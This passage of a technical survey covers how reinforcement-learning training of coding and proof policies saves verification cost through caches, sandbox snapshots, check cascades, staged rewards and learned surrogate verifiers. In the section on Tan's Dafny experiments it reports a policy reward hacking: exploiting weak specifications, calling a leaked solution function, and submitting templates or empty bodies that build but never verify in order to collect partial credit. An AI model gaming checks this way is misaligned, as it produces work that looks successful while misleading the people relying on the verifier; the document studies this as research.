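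A busy server is less likely to push a program over its memory limit than over its time limit, since the program usually needs the same amount of memory regardless of load. The exception is when the sandboxes on a server are allotted more memory in total than the server has. If many of them use their full share at once, the operating system may stop a program that is still below its own limit. The training system should then rerun the check, because the policy did not cause the failure.

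## Reusing earlier results: caches and snapshots

A verifier can skip a check if it has already run the same one. This is easy for identical programs but much harder for an agent's commands, because a command's result may depend on how earlier commands changed the sandbox.

### Storing verdicts

Rollouts for the same prompt sometimes end in identical programs, and a policy that trains on a task several times may repeat an earlier program. If the check is deterministic, the verifier can store the result and look it up when the same program appears again. Ma and colleagues do this for identical submissions within a training step, while the Lean system of Chen, Fu and colleagues reuses results throughout the run.

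The cache finds a verdict by its key, usually a short fingerprint computed from everything that can affect the result:

- the submitted code or proof, character for character
- the tests, theorem or specification
- the versions of the compiler, libraries and checker
- the time and memory limits, and settings such as network access

If the cache key omits one of these, the cache will return outdated verdicts after that input changes. For example, if developers add a missing edge case to a test suite, a cache keyed only on the code will keep accepting programs that fail the new test.

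Storing the running time along with the result allows some results to be reused under a different time limit. A proof that Lean accepted in 12 seconds would also pass with a 60-second limit, but if a proof timed out after 13 seconds, we can't tell whether it would pass with 60.

Coding agents can use the same kind of cache for the final check, because the grader applies the patch to an untouched copy of the project. Identical patches therefore have the same cache key, even if the agents reached them by different routes.

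### When the stored verdict is wrong

The earlier 200-test suite rejects 18% of correct patches at random. If four rollouts in a group submit the same correct patch and the verifier tests each one separately, it rejects all four only 0.1% of the time. If it tests the patch once and reuses the result, it rejects all four 18% of the time. The cache then repeats that wrong rejection whenever a rollout submits the patch again, so the policy can learn to avoid a correct patch.

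A stored timeout has the same effect if the server was merely busy. The verifier can avoid this by storing only passes and definite failures, but then it has to repeat the checks that timed out, which are the slowest. *MS-TTRL* (2026), a method for problems with several valid answers, adds a third category for uncertain results. Its verifier scores each answer, and the cache stores high-scoring answers as correct and low-scoring ones as wrong. Answers with scores in between count as uncertain, and the verifier rechecks them when the problem returns.

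*Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) shows that sharing a random result between rollouts can even reverse what the policy learns. In its example, action A always earns 0.9, while action B earns 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, so A is better on average. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight choose each action, and all four B rollouts share one result. GRPO gives the B rollouts an advantage of +1 if that result is 1 and −1 if it is 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size between B's gain of 0.1 over A and its loss of 0.9. B's average advantage is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and the policy moves towards the worse action.

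Caching only partly explains this reversal. In groups of eight, GRPO favours B on average even when every call runs separately, though sharing results makes the effect about 2.5 times as strong. In groups of 64, GRPO favours A when calls run separately but B when they share results. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation favours the correct action in every case. Pass-or-fail rewards also avoid this particular reversal, because an unreliable program can at best tie with one that always passes. Gupta calculated these results for a two-action problem, without using a language model.

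### Commands that depend on earlier commands

If an agent prints a file with `cat foo.py`, patches it and prints it again, a cache that uses only the command as its key would return the old contents the second time. TVCACHE, built by Kumar and colleagues, avoids this by using the whole sequence of commands so far as the key.

For each task, TVCACHE keeps a tree that starts from the untouched sandbox. Each node stores a command, its output and sometimes a *snapshot*, a copy of the sandbox saved after that command. All rollouts for the task share the tree, including those in later passes through the training data.

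Suppose the first rollout prints the file, applies patch A, prints the file again and runs the tests. The table shows a second rollout that begins the same way.

| Command in the second rollout | Longest matching path in the tree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `cat foo.py` | print | Stored text of the original file |
| Apply patch A | print, patch A | Stored output, and no command runs |
| `cat foo.py` | print, patch A, print | Stored text of the patched file |
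| Build the project | print, patch A, print | No stored output, so the build has to run |

The build needs a sandbox that contains the patched file, but the second rollout has not run any commands yet. If the last matching node has a snapshot, TVCACHE *forks* it (starts a separate copy) and runs the build in the copy, leaving the original unchanged for other rollouts. If that node has no snapshot, TVCACHE reruns the three earlier commands in a new sandbox before the build, so the cache hits only postponed that work.

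Because TVCACHE matches the full history, two patches that differ by one space lead to different branches, even if the resulting programs behave identically. By default, it treats every command as a possible change, because a shell command can do almost anything. Developers can safely loosen the match by marking commands that only read. The cache then ignores these commands when it compares histories, so two agents that read the same files in a different order still match.

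The method assumes that a command's output depends only on its arguments and the state of the sandbox. A command that reads the clock or calls a website violates this assumption. Gupta ran the TVCACHE code with a scripted tool whose result alternated between 1 and 0. The cache ran the tool once and returned its first result 16 times. TVCACHE's guarantees don't cover such tools, so developers need to keep them out of the cache.

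Snapshots can also be incomplete. For command-line tasks, TVCACHE saves a Docker container's files, environment variables and current directory, but not its running processes, so an agent that started a web server could find it missing after a fork. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) copies the processes and their memory too, which matters for agents that operate a browser or desktop. Restoring a snapshot can't undo changes to an outside service.

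### What TVCACHE saved

Kumar and colleagues tested TVCACHE on the command-line, database and video tasks described earlier. They trained for ten passes over the command-line and database tasks and five passes over the video tasks.

| Workload | Policy | Average hit rate | Median time per tool call, without and with TVCACHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line, easy | 4B | 20.2% | 8.67 s and 1.40 s |
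| Command line, easy | 14B | 25.3% | 8.07 s and 2.35 s |
| Command line, medium | 4B | 14.2% | 18.68 s and 2.70 s |
| Command line, medium | 14B | 16.7% | 36.23 s and 6.53 s |
| Database queries | 7B | 33.1% | Not given, but a hit cuts 57 ms to 6.5 ms |
| Questions about videos | 30B | 64.3% | Not given |

The largest reduction in median time, by a factor of 6.9, came with the lowest hit rate, 14.2%. If those 14.2% of calls took no time and the others took as long as before, total tool time would fall by about 14%. Most of the gain came from prewarming rather than from reusing results. Prewarming means starting sandboxes in advance, both fresh ones and copies of saved ones, which removes the wait for containers to start and stop.

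With 16 tasks per batch, four rollouts per task and ten saved sandboxes per task, prewarming may require TVCACHE to create 640 containers within a short time. TVCACHE had to limit the rate of requests to keep Docker stable.

The paper's expected speed-up of 2.9 for database queries is the hit rate multiplied by the speed-up of a hit. Averaging the times of hits and misses instead gives 40 milliseconds per query, a speed-up of 1.4. Since tools took 7% of rollout time in this workload, the cache would shorten the average rollout by about 2%.

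The video tasks benefited most from reuse, with hit rates rising from 34% to about 74%. Every rollout has to load and preprocess the video first, so these calls almost always match. Caption requests also match often because their arguments are segment numbers. Free-text questions match least because two questions with the same meaning can use different words. Caching the captions cut paid model usage to about a third.

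Training rewards followed nearly the same curves with and without TVCACHE for all three types of task. This fits the claim that an exact cache doesn't change learning, although the final policies could still differ in small ways that don't show up in the reward curves.

### When a snapshot pays for itself

Saving a sandbox takes time, and so does restoring it. TVCACHE saves one after a command only if

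time to rerun the command > time to save + time to restore

This rule is exact if one later rollout continues from the snapshot. If n rollouts are expected to continue from it, saving pays off when

n × (time to rerun − time to restore) > time to save

Suppose saving takes five seconds and restoring takes three. The table shows how many later uses a snapshot needs to break even.

| Time to rerun | Uses needed |
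|---|---|
| 60 s | 0.09 |
| 20 s | 0.29 |
| 8 s | 1 |
| 4 s | 5 |
| 2 s | Never worth saving |

A snapshot after a one-minute build is worthwhile even if only one in ten is ever used. At the same odds, a snapshot after a 20-second command isn't, but TVCACHE would save one because the command takes more than 8 seconds. Applying the rule to each command separately can also miss useful snapshots. Thirty one-second commands in a row would never trigger one, even though repeating them all takes 30 seconds. The time to rerun should therefore include everything since the last snapshot.

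When a snapshot is missing from memory, BunshinRL can similarly start from the nearest earlier one and replay the commands in between, if that is faster than loading the missing snapshot from disk. The replay can run while the policy is generating its next action, so it may cause no delay.

Faster saving makes snapshots worthwhile for more commands. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) measured 1.9 seconds to save a repository sandbox. With that save time and the same three-second restore, the 20-second command needs only 0.11 expected uses to justify a snapshot. *SPROUT* (2026) saves the disk after every turn but stores only the blocks that changed. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves the contents of memory as well as the disk while the agent waits for the policy's next output. When saving adds no delay, a snapshot is worthwhile for any command that takes longer to rerun than to restore, as long as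 there is enough storage.

The replay method of Li, Wang and colleagues restores sandboxes to try different actions, so it depends heavily on how long snapshots and replays take. Forking the sandboxes took 36 of the 171 seconds needed for a group of 64 rollouts. With a fixed budget of GPU time, the trained policy solved 36.2% of test tasks, compared with 33.4% for ordinary GRPO. When snapshots and replays took twice as long, it solved 34.8%, and when they took four times as long, it solved 33.2% and the advantage disappeared. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact break-even point is uncertain.

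### Filling the cache before training

If developers know which tool calls to expect, they can run them all beforehand. *MM-VeriAgent* (Li, Xia et al., 2026) trains a policy to detect misleading posts that combine an image and text. The policy can call nine tools, such as a web search or a detector for AI-generated images. Before training, a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, worked through each post five times, and the system stored the output of every tool that GPT-5-mini used.

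During training, the cache looks up results by post and tool name only. When it was built from five teacher rollouts per post, every call found a stored result, and rollout time fell from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds per post. The 6.5 seconds excludes the time to build the cache, which took 10,000 teacher rollouts for the 2,000 posts used for reinforcement learning. One pass of training with four rollouts per post needs 8,000 rollouts, so the cache saves the most time when training passes over the posts several times.

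Matching this loosely works because each tool always receives the same post as its input and changes nothing, so the order of the calls doesn't matter. For a coding agent, such a cache would return the same output for every `cat` command in a task, even if the agent asked for a different file or had changed files in between. Tools with free-form arguments need a stricter match, and stored web search results go out of date.

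*CacheRL* (Islam, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) accepts inexact matches even for tools with varied arguments. If no stored call matches exactly, the cache returns the output of a similar one or, if there is none, a more generic result. No tool runs during training, but the policy may write a bad answer because it received the wrong information. To allow for this, when matches are poor, the reward gives less weight to answer quality and more to whether the policy used its tools properly. Removing this adjustment reduced performance by 17.2%, which suggests that the wrong outputs had a substantial effect on the reward.

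### Similar rollouts and exploration

An exact cache for agents works only while rollouts issue the same commands. If two rollouts that have matched so far choose the same next command 90% of the time, they have a 59% chance of still matching after five commands and a 12% chance after 20. At 80% agreement, those chances fall to 33% and 1%. Results from fixed opening steps are therefore much easier to reuse than results from later work on a difficult repair.

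More exploration should lower the hit rate if nothing else changes. But the cache also grows, so later rollouts have more stored paths to match, and training can make the policy more consistent. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, hit rates rose during training. The larger model repeated itself more, and on easy command-line tasks it had a higher hit rate than the smaller one, even with half as many rollouts per task.

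Stored paths can also become less useful as the policy changes. BunshinRL served tool calls from stored paths and from commands that a small model predicted and ran while the policy was still writing. It served 40% of calls in the first pass through its desktop tasks and 65% in the third, but the rate dropped in the fifth. Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy making calls it had not made before. Stored paths added 10 to 13 percentage points to the rate achieved by prediction alone. Together, the two methods cut the time for one pass from 20.8 minutes to 17.0, while prediction alone saved 1.6 minutes.

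Neither experiment varied how much the policy explored, so the size of that effect is unknown. Runs that use each task only once would also have no earlier passes to draw on and could reuse only results shared by rollouts in the same group. Caching within a group saves the most when the rollouts are nearly identical, but such rollouts are also likely to get the same verdict, and GRPO learns nothing from a group whose verdicts all match. Making the policy less varied to raise the cache hit rate would therefore save tool time but weaken the training signal.

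## Cheap checks first: cascades and lower-fidelity simulation

When the cache holds no verdict for a program, the verifier can still avoid many full checks by running cheap ones first. In a *cascade*, only programs that pass one check go on to the next. Suppose a compile check takes 1 second and rejects 40% of programs, a quick test takes 5 seconds and rejects 30% of the rest, and the full test suite takes 300 seconds. Then 60% of programs reach the quick test and 42% reach the full suite, so the average cost per program is

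1 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.42 × 300 = 130 seconds

instead of 300. For 512 rollouts, this cuts processor time from about 43 core-hours to 18.

A program that reaches the full suite finishes its checks after 306 seconds, slightly later than without the cascade. The cascade therefore shortens a synchronous step only if programs have to queue for workers, not if every check in the batch has its own core. The saving also shrinks as the policy improves. If each early check rejects only 5% of programs, the average time per program rises to 277 seconds.

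### Which check to run first

An early check, or *gate*, is worth running if

its cost < its rejection probability × the cost of the checks after it

The quick test takes 5 seconds and saves an average of 0.3 × 300 = 90 seconds. It would still save more time than it takes if it rejected only 2% of programs.

If the checks are independent, running them in increasing order of cost divided by rejection probability gives the lowest expected cost. Suppose checks A and B have costs *a* and *b* and rejection probabilities *p* and *q*. The expected cost is *a* + (1 − *p*)*b* if A runs first and *b* + (1 − *q*)*a* if B runs first. The first total is smaller when *a*/*p* < *b*/*q*.

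Running the fastest check first can increase the average time per program. Suppose one check takes 1 second and rejects 2% of programs, while another takes 10 seconds and rejects half. Dividing running time by the fraction rejected gives 50 for the first check and 20 for the second, and the check with the lower ratio should run first. Starting with the 10-second check takes 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 10.8 seconds when starting with the 1-second check.

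If two checks catch the same faults, the second rejects few of the programs that pass the first, so developers should measure the second check's rejection rate on those programs. Some orders of checks are also impossible, since a program has to compile before it can run.

The cost of a check should include the price of the hardware as well as the time. In *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent at Huawei to write kernels for the company's Ascend accelerators. The verifier analyses each submitted kernel's code without running it, compiles it, compares its output with a reference and then measures its speed. It stops at the first failure, so it doesn't use accelerator time to measure the speed of a kernel that gives wrong results.

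### Gates that can change the verdict

A program that doesn't compile, or that fails one test from the full suite, would fail the full suite anyway. Checking for these failures first saves time without changing a pass-or-fail reward, except when flaky tests give inconsistent results.

Other gates, such as a limit on program length or a learned model that screens proofs before Lean checks them, only correlate with the full check, so they reject some correct work. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured this for language models that judge answers to hard mathematics problems. One strong judge rejected 46% of answers, although only 39% were wrong. It accepted about 5% of the wrong answers, so it must have rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. This estimate is imprecise because the 46% rejection rate has a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 53%.

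A weaker judge accepted 42% of the wrong answers, which is a serious fault in the system that Rajput and colleagues studied because it delivers accepted answers to users without another check. In a training cascade, the full check would reject those answers. Letting wrong work through the gate therefore only adds time, but rejecting correct work changes the reward, so developers should set uncertain gates to reject only the clearest failures.

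Developers sometimes want an early check to reject submissions that later tests would accept. Zhou and colleagues' code analysis rejects submissions that avoid writing a kernel in Triton, the required programming language, even if their output is correct.

### How a 5% wrongful rejection rate affects the reward

Suppose the full check is exact, but a gate rejects 5% of correct rollouts at random. A correct rollout then earns 0.95 on average instead of 1, and a wrong one still earns 0. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the effect of such errors on GRPO. The average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by

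(1 − FN − FP) / √(q(1 − q))

where FN is the share of correct rollouts that the verifier rejects, FP is the share of wrong rollouts that it accepts, and q is the share of all rollouts that pass. In this example, FN is 0.05 and FP is 0.

| Correct rollouts | Gap without wrongful rejections | Gap with 5% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.24 | −3% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.90 | −5% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.70 | −19% |

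Like flaky tests, the gate does the most harm on tasks that the policy has nearly mastered. When 90% of rollouts are correct, the gate wrongly rejects 4.5% of all rollouts, and these make up almost a third of the failures that the policy learns from.

Random rejections seem to do little lasting damage, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to rewards from unit tests. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the policy's best average test reward was 0.892 when the verifier rejected 5% of correct programs and 0.896 when it rejected 50%. But each setting had only one training run, and the best score doesn't show how long the policy took to reach it.

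A gate that always rejects one valid method does more harm, because the policy then stops using that method. A short time limit may similarly cause the policy to stop using slow kinds of proof.

Developers can look for such errors by running the full check on a random sample of rejected rollouts. In the example cascade, the quick test rejects 18% of programs, and running the full suite on a tenth of those would add an average of 5.4 seconds per program. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a similar process for mathematics, in which a small language model rechecks answers that a fast rule-based checker has rejected.

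### Partial credit for early stages

A cascade also records how far each failed rollout got. A *staged reward* gives partial credit for this progress, as in Jing and colleagues' training on fast programs. Zhou and colleagues give a kernel 0.02 for passing the code analysis, 0.15 for compiling and up to 0.60 for the share of test cases it passes. A kernel that passes every case gets another 0.13, plus up to 0.40 for speed. A kernel that compiles but fails every case scores 0.17, one that passes nine cases in ten scores 0.71, and a correct one scores at least 0.90.

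They also use these scores to reward segments of a long rollout. A segment ends when the text grows too long and the agent replaces its history with a summary. Half of a segment's reward comes from the final score and half from the change in score during the segment. A segment that raises the score from 0.17 to 0.90 gets credit for the repair, and one that breaks a working kernel gets a penalty, even if the agent later fixes it.

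In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used a simpler staged reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write verified Dafny programs. The system first builds the program with verification turned off and runs the verifier only if the build succeeds. The reward is 0 if the program fails to build, weakens the specification or turns off verification. Otherwise, it is 1 if the program verifies and 0.1 if it only builds. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, and the run made about 200,000 verifier calls.

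Tan then inspected the outputs for five held-out tasks and found that the policy was earning much of its reward without solving the intended problems:

- **Weak specifications.** One task required only that the result was not negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed.
- **Leaked solutions.** Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the policy simply called it.
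- **Building without verifying.** The policy moved towards short, repeated templates that built but did not always verify.

Only the last of these exploits the staged credit. It can't explain most of the increase, because a program that builds but doesn't verify earns at most 0.1. For the average to reach 0.581, at least 53% of the programs must have verified. The main problem was therefore the specifications, which would also have made a pass-or-fail reward misleading.

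Partial credit can still matter a great deal on tasks that the policy can't yet solve. If one program in a group of eight builds and none verifies, GRPO gives that program an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to verify and had earned 1. Once the policy sometimes succeeds, programs that only build can get a negative advantage instead. If one program verifies, three only build and four fail to build, the three that only build get −0.20 because their reward is below the group's average.

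Tan next removed tasks with unfaithful, leaky or trivial specifications, which left 1,149 of 2,334. In a new run on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 but ended at 0.097. The final figure is an average staged reward, although the thesis later treats it as a success rate of 9.7%. A policy whose programs always built but never verified would earn almost the same reward, 0.1. A few verified programs among many that failed to build could also produce an average of 0.097.

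A later run used a 30-billion-parameter model, gave it up to four attempts per task and showed it the verifier's messages. Building still earned a reward of 0.1. By the end, about 67% of held-out attempts built but only about 10% verified, though the policy solved 31.1% of tasks within four attempts. In more than half of the training rollouts whose first attempt failed, the edits later shrank to empty or nearly empty ones. In one, the second attempt had an empty body, which built and so qualified for partial credit.

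Ma and colleagues greatly improved their results on Dafny by giving partial credit for conditions that the solver had proved. Each proved condition is part of the full proof, whereas a program can compile without being any closer to being proved.

### Simulation at several levels of fidelity

Simulators can also run a version that needs less compute before the full one. *Fidelity* is how closely the first version matches the full one. None of the examples below trains a language model.

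*PPAAS* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to choose component dimensions in analog circuits. A circuit has to meet its specification despite variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature, so engineers simulate it under many combinations of these, called corners. *PPAAS* simulates each circuit under normal conditions first and runs the other corners only if it passes. If there were 15 other corners and 80% of circuits failed under normal conditions, this would take an average of 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 4 simulations per circuit instead of 16.

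This gate affects the reward, which depends partly on how well a circuit performs, but it doesn't change which circuits pass overall, because one that fails under normal conditions can't pass. A circuit the gate rejects is scored on normal conditions, while one it lets through is scored on its worst corner. Kim and colleagues say that skipping simulations therefore makes the training data less informative. They compensate by making the reward also depend on which stage each circuit passed and by choosing training targets near the limit of what the policy has achieved. They report that the whole method, not the gate alone, uses simulations about 4.1 times as efficiently as earlier methods.

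Another approach is to train the policy on a fast approximation, then finish training on the full simulation. Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models*, tested this on a simulated call centre with four staff. Every half hour, the policy decides which staff answer calls and which do office work. The fast approximation, called a *surrogate*, was a small neural network trained on 200 earlier runs to imitate the simulation.

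| | Full simulation only | Surrogate first |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 80 runs, 116 s | 10 s on the surrogate, then fewer than 5 runs |
| Changed reward | 130 runs, 208 s | 10 s on the surrogate, then 55 runs, 90 s in total |

For the original reward, Ghasemloo and colleagues report a speedup of about four times if they count the 27 seconds it took to train the surrogate, and up to ten times if they don't. Their timings suggest a smaller speedup. Five full runs take about 7 seconds, so the total is 44 seconds with surrogate training and 17 without, which is 2.6 or 6.7 times as fast. Neither figure includes the 200 full runs that produced the surrogate's training data. At 1.45 seconds each, those runs would take 290 seconds, longer than training on the full simulation alone. The method saves time when the data already exist or when developers reuse the surrogate for several training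 runs.

The saving was only about twofold after the reward changed. The new reward penalized waits above 1 for one group of customers, instead of above 2, and the surrogate's waiting times were typically off by about 1. The surrogate may have been too inaccurate for the stricter limit, which would have left the policy with more to relearn on the full simulation.

Training can also use both versions throughout. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that simply pooling their data makes the policy optimize a biased objective. It proposes control variates, which use the cheap simulation only to reduce random error. The system runs both simulations on a few cases and the cheap one on many more, then estimates the average full score as

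average full score on the few − c × (average cheap score on the few − average cheap score on the many)

where c is a constant that developers choose to minimize the error. If the few cases happen to be easy, both simulations score them too highly, and the correction removes much of that excess. With plenty of cheap runs and a correlation of 0.9 between the two scores, the variance falls to 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its original value, as if there were five times as many full runs. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 75%.

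The best level of fidelity can also change during training. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) trained a simulated running robot using simulators with the correct gravity or with gravity 1.25, 2 or 2.75 times as strong. Within a fixed cost budget, choosing the simulator adaptively worked better than using only the cheapest or only the most accurate one.

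### Predicting the reward before the rollout ends

For a coding agent, the rollout can take far longer than the final tests. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) stops each rollout after 40 turns and predicts its final reward from the work so far. Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol compares successful and failed rollouts for each task and writes criteria that distinguish them, such as whether the agent has found the faulty code or tested its edit. During training, a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scores the unfinished rollouts on these criteria, and the weighted score is used as the reward instead of running the tests.

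The predictions are not very accurate. When two earlier rollouts had different test results, the criteria ranked the better one higher 72.9% of the time. The criteria came from the same set of rollouts, so this figure is probably too high for new ones. During training, agreement with the tests averaged 60.9% over 21,938 pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because an agent can still recover or make a mistake after turn 40.

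The policy still learned at least as well as it did with real tests. Yao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model three times, each time on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| Full rollouts, test rewards | 49.7% |
| Test rewards, but learning only from the first 40 turns | 49.8% |
| Rollouts stopped at 40 turns, predicted rewards | 51.6% |

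The lead of 1.9 points is small, and the reported error margins don't include variation between training runs. The token saving is clearer, since the policy and the scoring model together used 52.7% fewer tokens than full rollouts over the same number of training steps. The average rollout length fell from 60.2 turns to 37.3. The system also discarded fewer groups for having identical scores (9.9% instead of 34.3%), because unfinished rollouts can get different scores even when all of them would pass or all would fail.

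Stopping every rollout at turn 40 also removes the longest stragglers. But the 52.7% doesn't include the earlier rollouts, which had to run to the end and through the tests, or the work of writing and refining the criteria. As with the call-centre surrogate, this initial work is easier to recoup when developers already have the data or train on the same tasks repeatedly.

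## Reward models that replace test execution

Yao and colleagues used general-purpose language models to predict the test results of unfinished rollouts. Developers can also train a model, called a *surrogate verifier*, on past test results and use its predictions as rewards. Surrogate verifiers are most attractive for repository tasks, where developers otherwise have to build every project and get its tests working before training can start.

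### Learning from past test results

Building a surrogate for code usually takes four steps:

1. One or more policies attempt many tasks.
2. The system runs the real tests once on each finished attempt and labels it as a pass or a fail.
3. A language model learns to predict the label from the patch alone, or from the whole rollout.
4. During reinforcement learning, the model's score replaces the verdict.

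The model answers the question of whether the patch solves the task with a single word, and the score is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built a surrogate this way. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so it runs about as fast as a much smaller model. The team collected more than 400,000 rollouts from two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, of which about 100,000 were usable for training. They also removed tasks that no rollout had solved, because the tests may have been unfair.

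The surrogate needs a long context window because it scores the whole rollout. Only 12.5% of the rollouts fit in 32,000 tokens, while 99.5% fit in 128,000. The surrogate also needs a lot of training data. When it was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, giving it more attempts to choose from could make its choice worse, because each extra attempt was another chance for a wrong patch to get a very high score.

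### Picking the best attempt is not enough

A common test for a surrogate is to let it choose the best of several attempts at the same task. When SWE-RM chose from 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 74.6%.

How well a surrogate chooses among attempts can be a misleading guide to how well it works as a reward in training. Shum and colleagues compared two early surrogates that improved results by almost the same amount when used to choose an attempt, 4.7% and 4.5%. When used as rewards, one led to steady learning, but the other made training unstable until it collapsed.

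An invented group of four rollouts shows how this can happen. Both surrogates in the table score a correct rollout highest, so they choose the best attempt equally well.

| Rollout | Score from A | Advantage | Score from B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.50 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.3 | −1.27 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.6 | +0.12 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

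GRPO learns from all four scores. With surrogate B, it strongly penalizes a correct rollout and slightly rewards a wrong one.

AUC measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, A has an AUC of 1 and B has 0.5. The AUCs of the two real surrogates differed by 0.095.

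AUC can also be misleading if it compares rollouts from different tasks. Shum and colleagues computed it over 16,000 rollouts from 500 tasks. A surrogate that could only tell easy tasks from hard ones would score above 0.5, but it would give every rollout in a GRPO group the same score, so the policy would learn nothing.

Shum and colleagues argue that *calibration* matters too: rollouts scored 0.9 should be correct 90% of the time. The surrogate that caused the collapse had about three times the calibration error of the other one. However, their mathematical argument uses a simpler training method than GRPO. With GRPO, raising every score in a group by the same amount doesn't change the advantages, so calibration errors do harm when they differ between rollouts in the group. The two surrogates also differed in AUC and training data, so we can't tell from the experiment how much calibration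 contributed to the collapse.

### What the three-point gain compares

The main experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes advantages in the same way. Each step used 64 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. The policy solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified when trained with rewards from tests alone, and 54.8% when trained with rewards from both tests and SWE-RM.

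The combined reward is the surrogate's score, plus 1 if the tests pass or minus 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish. The system therefore still ran the tests, and the surrogate added GPU work. The surrogate's benefit was a more detailed reward, which can differ between rollouts with the same test result.

The comparison may also make the surrogate look better than it is. The run with tests alone used only tests that reproduce the reported fault. Results from Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that many patches pass such tests but would fail SWE-bench Verified because they break existing features. A reward from the full test suite might have produced a better policy.

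The run that used SWE-RM alone is more relevant to verification costs. It learned faster at first than the run with tests, but made less progress later. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
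| Both | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Weaker surrogate only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests. A weaker reward model, trained on 5,000 examples instead of 100,000, did far worse, so using less labelled data can lead to worse results later.

### An agent that inspects the repository

SWE-RM scores a rollout without looking at any other files in the project. Zeng and colleagues built Dockerless, a surrogate that explores the project before it judges a patch. It receives the task description, the policy's patch and a *reference patch* that is known to be correct. It then works in three stages:

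1. It writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else it might break.
2. For each question, a separate agent searches the project with read-only commands and returns an answer with evidence from the code.
3. The model reads the answers and both patches, and scores the policy's patch.

In one example, the policy fixed a colour setting in the plotting library Matplotlib with code that looked quite different from the reference patch. The patch passed the real tests, but DeepSWE Verifier, an earlier surrogate, scored it 0.035. Dockerless detected that the fix covered both axes of the plot and scored it 0.996.

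To train Dockerless, Zeng and colleagues had a larger model, GLM-5, carry out the three stages on patches with known test results. They kept only the examples in which GLM-5's verdict matched the tests, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on them. These examples cover 3,700 tasks.

On patches from SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier surrogate and 0.76 for GPT-5.4. Exploring the project explains only a small part of this lead, since the AUC was already 0.78 when the model generated no questions. The reference patch and training on labelled examples probably account for most of it. On a second set covering several programming languages, Dockerless reached an AUC of 0.72.

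Zeng and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with different rewards for 50 steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks it solved.

| Policy | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Trained with DeepSWE Verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Trained with Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
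| Trained with real tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Dockerless came close to real tests, but the comparison was undemanding. Real tests improved the policy by only 0.4 to 3.6 points, which left little room for a difference. Training also lasted only 50 steps, so the policy had little time to learn to exploit the surrogate's mistakes.

The two runs differed in their environments as well as their rewards. In the run with real tests, the policy worked in a sandbox with the project's dependencies installed, while the Dockerless run used the same minimal Linux image for every task, plus a copy of the project's files. The policy could still run commands in that image, but often couldn't run the project itself. This makes the tasks harder. When Zeng and colleagues gave four leading models the minimal image, the share of tasks the models solved fell by 7.1 points on average.

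The loss may be larger for compiled languages. Before reinforcement learning, Zeng and colleagues compared policies fine-tuned on rollouts from full environments with those fine-tuned on rollouts from the minimal image. The policies trained on full environments scored 7.0 points higher for Rust and 13.3 points higher for C, while scores for the common languages differed by at most 2.5 points. The team suggests that the policy benefits from seeing compiler errors, but doesn't consider results from two languages proof.

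### Predicting whether a test is useful

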